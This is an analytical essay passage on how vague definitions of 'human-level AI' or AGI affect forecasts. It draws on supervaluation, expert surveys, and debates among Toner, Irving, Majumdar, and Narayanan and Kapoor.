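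The choice between "some definition" and "every definition" matters a great deal for 2030. The probability that AI will meet at least one reasonable definition of human level by then is at least 90 per cent, while the probability that it will meet all of them is at most 10 per cent. Dropping the requirement of consciousness raises the second figure only to between 30 and 40 per cent, which still leaves a gap of at least 50 points.

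Vagueness about what counts as human level makes a large difference to claims that AI will reach it by a particular date. It makes little difference to the claim that AI will eventually reach it, unless one of the reasonable definitions may be impossible to meet. Suppose that each year AI has a 10 per cent chance of meeting one definition and a 1 per cent chance of meeting a harder one, if it hasn't already. The chances that it meets them within ten years are 65 per cent and 10 per cent, but within 500 years both are above 99 per cent.

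A long list of definitions need not make it much less likely that AI will meet all of them. If somebody accepts forty definitions and gives each a 99 per cent chance, the probability of meeting all forty could be as low as 60 per cent, but only if AI failed each definition in a separate set of futures. Extinction or a permanent ban would probably make AI fail most of the forty at once, so if those are the main dangers, the probability of meeting all of them stays close to 99 per cent.

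### Truth on every sharpening

Supervaluation, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, closely fits the every-definition reading. It holds that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every acceptable way, and otherwise neither. For example, no exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't. Anyone could make the word "bald" precise by choosing a number, though some choices would be absurd. A man without a single hair is bald on every acceptable choice, and a man with a full head of hair is bald on none. For some men in between, the acceptable choices disagree, so there is no right answer.

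In late 2026, "Human-level AI exists" was true if passing the Turing test is enough and false on several stricter definitions. If all of these definitions are acceptable, the sentence was neither true nor false, so no one said anything true by announcing in September that AGI had arrived, or by denying it.

Supervaluation also helps to explain why vagueness is a bigger problem for a predicted date than for the claim that AI will eventually reach human level. Suppose there are three acceptable definitions, and AI first meets one in 2025, another in 2035 and the third in 2060. "Human-level AI first arrived in 2035" is true on one definition and false on the other two, so it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for 2025 and 2060. Yet "human-level AI arrives in some year" is true on all three definitions, so it is true. A person can consistently believe that AI will reach human level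 and that there is no fact about which year it will happen.

The long-run claim can't be false as long as the Turing test is an acceptable sharpening. If consciousness were also an acceptable requirement and AI never became conscious, the claim would be neither true nor false. This seems unfair to opponents, who could never be completely right. They can reply that the Turing test isn't an acceptable sharpening, since a machine can pass it by making small talk.

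Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have exact boundaries that people can't discover. On that view, "human-level" has one correct meaning, and a person who doesn't know it should average the probabilities across the candidate meanings. With equal weights, the long-run probabilities of 99, 97 and 60 per cent average about 85 per cent, and the probabilities for 2030 average about 47 per cent. A definition that AI can't meet lowers the probability of the long-run claim only in proportion to its weight, whereas under supervaluation it prevents the claim from being true.

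Supporters of either theory still have to decide which definitions belong on the list, and "acceptable" is itself a vague word.

### How wording changes the answers researchers give

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116.

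These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys had found the same gap of more than sixty years, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

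Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, but the wording differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

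It seems likely that respondents gave later dates partly because thinking about particular jobs brings to mind difficulties that thinking about "every task" doesn't. Expecting a disaster seems less likely to explain a delay of about 70 years, because many respondents would have had to expect a very long interruption.

Even with the same definition, researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Those asked to name a year for a given probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a given year gave it the same chance within 34 years.

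Some of the forecasts have also aged badly. The researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than three years. Asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the researchers most often named computer and mathematical jobs. The dates of 2047 and 2116 are therefore better evidence of how researchers answered in 2023 than of when the predicted events will happen.

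The aggregate forecasts in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are no evidence about whether human-level AI will ever exist, because the method used to produce them assumes that it will. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a gamma curve, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Every gamma curve climbs towards 100 per cent over time. Suppose a researcher gives 10 per cent for the next ten years, 20 per cent for twenty and 30 per cent for fifty, but believes that the chance will never exceed 35 per cent. The fitted curve will still pass 50 per cent at some later date and keep rising.

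### Surveys that allowed "never"

An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), did let people answer "never". In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people, including some of the most cited AI researchers, by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents could choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never".

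Only 4.1 per cent of respondents ticked "never" for the 50 per cent mark. For the 90 per cent mark, 16.5 per cent did, meaning they thought the chance would always stay below 90 per cent. So about five in six were at least 90 per cent confident that such machines would exist eventually. This is unusually direct evidence of what experts thought about the long-run claim, but respondents answered on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out many of the ways the claim could fail.

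The sample also leans towards people with a special interest in the subject. Only 31 per cent of those invited took part, and the largest group of respondents had attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Nearly 18 per cent of respondents ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to building such machines, over four times as many as said that the chance would never reach 50 per cent.

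People polled at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, fifty years after the original workshop, were far more pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Asked for the earliest date when machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41 per cent of 123 voters chose "never". But asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 14 per cent of 110 voters chose "never".

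"Every other aspect" drew about three times as large a share of "never" answers as "human thought" did, from much the same audience on the same day. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions differ in more than one respect, but the result fits the arithmetic of the two readings. Most people think AI will eventually do a great deal of what humans do, but when the question says "every", a person who thinks of a single exception can answer "never".

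### Newer surveys

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports separate forecasts for whether AGI will arrive and when. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its regular panel for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80 per cent. If the panel did reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

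Quoting only "2050" would leave out the 20 per cent. If the medians belonged to a single forecaster, that person would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and an even chance only by the late 2050s. The missing 20 per cent includes arrival after 2100 and futures in which AI meets the definition but half the panel denies it, so it isn't the probability that AGI never arrives.

The institute's definition is much more precise than most. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet a footnote in the same article describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. This is a higher standard, so even a carefully written definition can shift when people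 summarise it.

The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" has changed more than once. In 2013 it meant AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human, and by 2023 it meant AI that could do every task better than people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses almost the same term for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Sarma and colleagues discuss the gap between 2047 and 2116 but quote the 2013 definition instead of the one the 2023 researchers had read.

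| Survey | What the forecast is about | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | every cognitive task, better | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

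The rows differ in respondents, date and definition, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from wording alone. AI Impacts has also published results from a 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Arguing about the term near the goal

Disputes over what "AGI" means have grown as AI has improved. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the term pointed in a useful direction, and nobody needed to know exactly which idea a speaker meant. She thinks today's systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

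Toner describes three people who use the term "AGI". One means a chatbot with good tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. They may think they are discussing the same thing, but the first is talking about the present and the other two about a possibly distant future. Toner would have retired the term in 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI wasn't.

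The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar observation in June 2026 with a different analogy, a drive to the Bay Area. In his view, people argue more about the term because the goal is near. A driver leaving New York, some 2,900 miles away, doesn't need to know whether the passenger wants Oakland or San Jose, which are about 40 miles apart. With 80 miles to go, the driver does need to know, and the two may well argue about it, but their argument is no sign that they are lost or that the Bay Area doesn't exist.

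Both therefore expect disputes to increase as AI gets closer to human level. They disagree about whether there is a real destination. Irving thinks there is, and that its vague boundaries matter only to people who are almost there. Toner predicts that within ten years people will see that AGI was never a specific milestone, and that talk of "reaching" it will seem misguided.

Which picture is better depends on how far apart the definitions are. In Irving's image, the Bay Area is small compared with the drive from New York, so someone who reaches one edge will soon reach the other. Toner points out that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, large gaps between them are likely. If conscious AI comes a century after AI that can do office work, or never comes,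 Irving's image understates the time between meeting the first definition and meeting the last.

A wide range of definitions of "human level" is less of a problem for the long-run claim than for a forecast, because "eventually" allows time for AI to meet them all. A definition that AI could never meet would be a problem. One example might be a definition that requires a machine to do everything people do "exactly like the human brain", if that phrase rules out anything made of silicon.

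Disputes about AGI don't prove that human-level AI is near, because people also argue about it when money and reputations depend on the answer. One reader of Toner's essay recalls that the term had a fairly standard meaning a decade or so ago, and suspects that people who want to announce a success have been loosening it since. Such people would have a reason to do that whether or not AI was close to human level.

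### Whether there is any general intelligence to reach

A more radical objection is that there is no such thing as "general intelligence", so AI can't reach it. LeCun's complaint that human intelligence is specialised doesn't support this, because he is only objecting to the word "general". AI can match a specialised set of abilities too, and LeCun has no doubt that it eventually will.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) gives a mathematical version of the objection. In his framework, anyone who claims that a system "is AGI" has to specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, memory, time and data the system may use. Without those details, he argues, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". He also rejects "human-level" as a definition, because people differ greatly and there is no standard list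 of tasks for comparing them with a machine.

His first theorem is that the same system can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a world that contains only a task the system does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. The same would be true of any person. A brilliant surgeon would be hopeless in a world of Portuguese crosswords, but nobody concludes that "competent surgeon" is undefined.

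Another theorem concerns small changes in the mix of tasks. Suppose a definition requires success on at least 95 per cent of tasks. A system that meets this definition will stop meeting it if enough tasks it can't do are added. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his theorem guarantees it only when the added tasks' share of the total is larger than the failure rate the definition allows, here 5 per cent. An accountant would also fall below 95 per cent if 6 per cent of the job became tasks they couldn't do. Very small changes are enough only if the system was barely passing before, or if the definition allows no failures.

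Majumdar is right that "human-level" needs a task list and a comparison group before anyone can test it. But people can supply these details, so the objection doesn't defeat the long-run claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, specifies the occupations, the share of tasks, the percentile of worker and the maximum cost. On the every-definition reading, the claim is that AI will eventually match people under any reasonable choice of such details. A claim about every *possible* set of tasks would be hopeless, because some conceivable tasks can't be done by any machine or person.

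He also argues that no computer program could reliably determine, for every system, whether it is AGI. The reasoning is similar to Turing's 1936 proof about whether programs stop. But people rarely need that kind of certainty. A system that failed 1 per cent or more of the tasks in some agreed collection would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones in a row, so passing them all would be much stronger evidence of ability than employers have when they hire staff.

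In his 2010 paper, Chalmers accepted that intelligence might not be a single thing, and restated his argument in terms of specific capacities, such as the ability to design AI systems. Proponents of the long-run claim can do the same by listing the abilities that matter, such as planning a project, learning a language, proving a theorem or comforting a child, and claiming that AI will eventually match people at each of them. An opponent then has to name an ability that AI won't match, and can't rely on doubts about whether general intelligence exists.

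The restatement "AI will match people at each ability" could be true of a thousand separate machines, each good at one thing, whereas a person has many abilities and can combine them. Anyone predicting a single system has to add that one machine will have all the listed abilities. They should probably also add the ability to choose between them, because a machine with many abilities would be little use if it applied the wrong one.

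### Standards that move

People have often raised the standard after AI met it. Chess was once a popular test of machine intelligence, but few people thought human-level AI had arrived when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Supporters of AI complain that critics will always find a new requirement, but critics could use the same point to object that AI will never reach a standard that always moves.

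Suppose people replace their definition of human level with a harder one every time AI meets it, and AI takes ten years to meet each new one. Then AI eventually meets every definition anyone proposes, but it meets the current one only for a moment before people replace it. Both sides could feel that events had proved them right. In this case, "AI will meet each definition" is true, but the similar-sounding claim "there will be a time when AI has met them all" is false.

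If somebody writes down a definition today, including which tasks count and how well people do them, later changes of mind can't affect whether AI meets it. The claim that AI will eventually reach human level is easiest to assess if it covers only definitions that people could reasonably hold now. Extending it to every definition that anyone might adopt in the future makes it much bolder, since nobody knows what those definitions will require.

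Raising a standard is sometimes fair. People used chess as a test because humans who play it well are usually good at other kinds of reasoning too. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without being good at other kinds of reasoning, so chess was a poor test for machines, and it was sensible to look for a better one. The same has now happened with research mathematics. If a human could prove a famous conjecture, that would be strong evidence that they could learn an ordinary office job, but it is much weaker evidence for an AI system.

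Honest revision of this kind has a limit, because the standard is human ability and each new test has to be one that people can pass. When nobody can find a task that people still do better, there is nothing left to add, and anyone who demands more is asking for something beyond human level. Reaching that point might take a very long time, since people can do an enormous number of things.

Human performance may also change, improving as people work with AI or declining as they let it do the difficult parts of their jobs. An AI compared with the workers of its day could therefore reach human level, or fall below it, without itself changing. The Forecasting Research Institute prevents this by comparing AI with how professionals performed in 2025. That makes the question easier to settle, though by 2060 the 2025 standard may no longer reflect how well people perform.

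### Whether arrival would be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of AI ability will have sudden effects on the world. New technology changes an economy only as people adopt it and reorganise their work around it, which takes years or decades. On this view, little would change immediately after a company announced AGI.

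The point at which AI reaches human level may be vague, but that is no reason to doubt that AI will eventually reach it. Night falls without any particular second at which it becomes dark, and it is still dark by midnight. AI could similarly reach human level over thirty years, one ability at a time, while people disagree about whether it has happened yet. By the end, AI would have reached human level on every definition that it can meet.

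The objection does weaken the common assumption that arrival would be important in itself. Toner suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world should name the specific development they think would do it. Her examples include AI that does all AI research, which might speed up progress enormously, and AI as adaptable as humans, which might cause massive and permanent job losses. She also lists self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still doubt that the economic changes would be sudden, but the two sides would then be arguing about the same event.

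The support for the long-run claim doesn't extend to all of these milestones. For each one, a supporter has to ask again whether people could build it and whether anyone would. AI companies have an obvious reason to automate their own research. It is harder to see who would pay for AI that no longer needed customers. Such AI might still come about if separate companies automated the mines, factories and power stations, each for its own profit.
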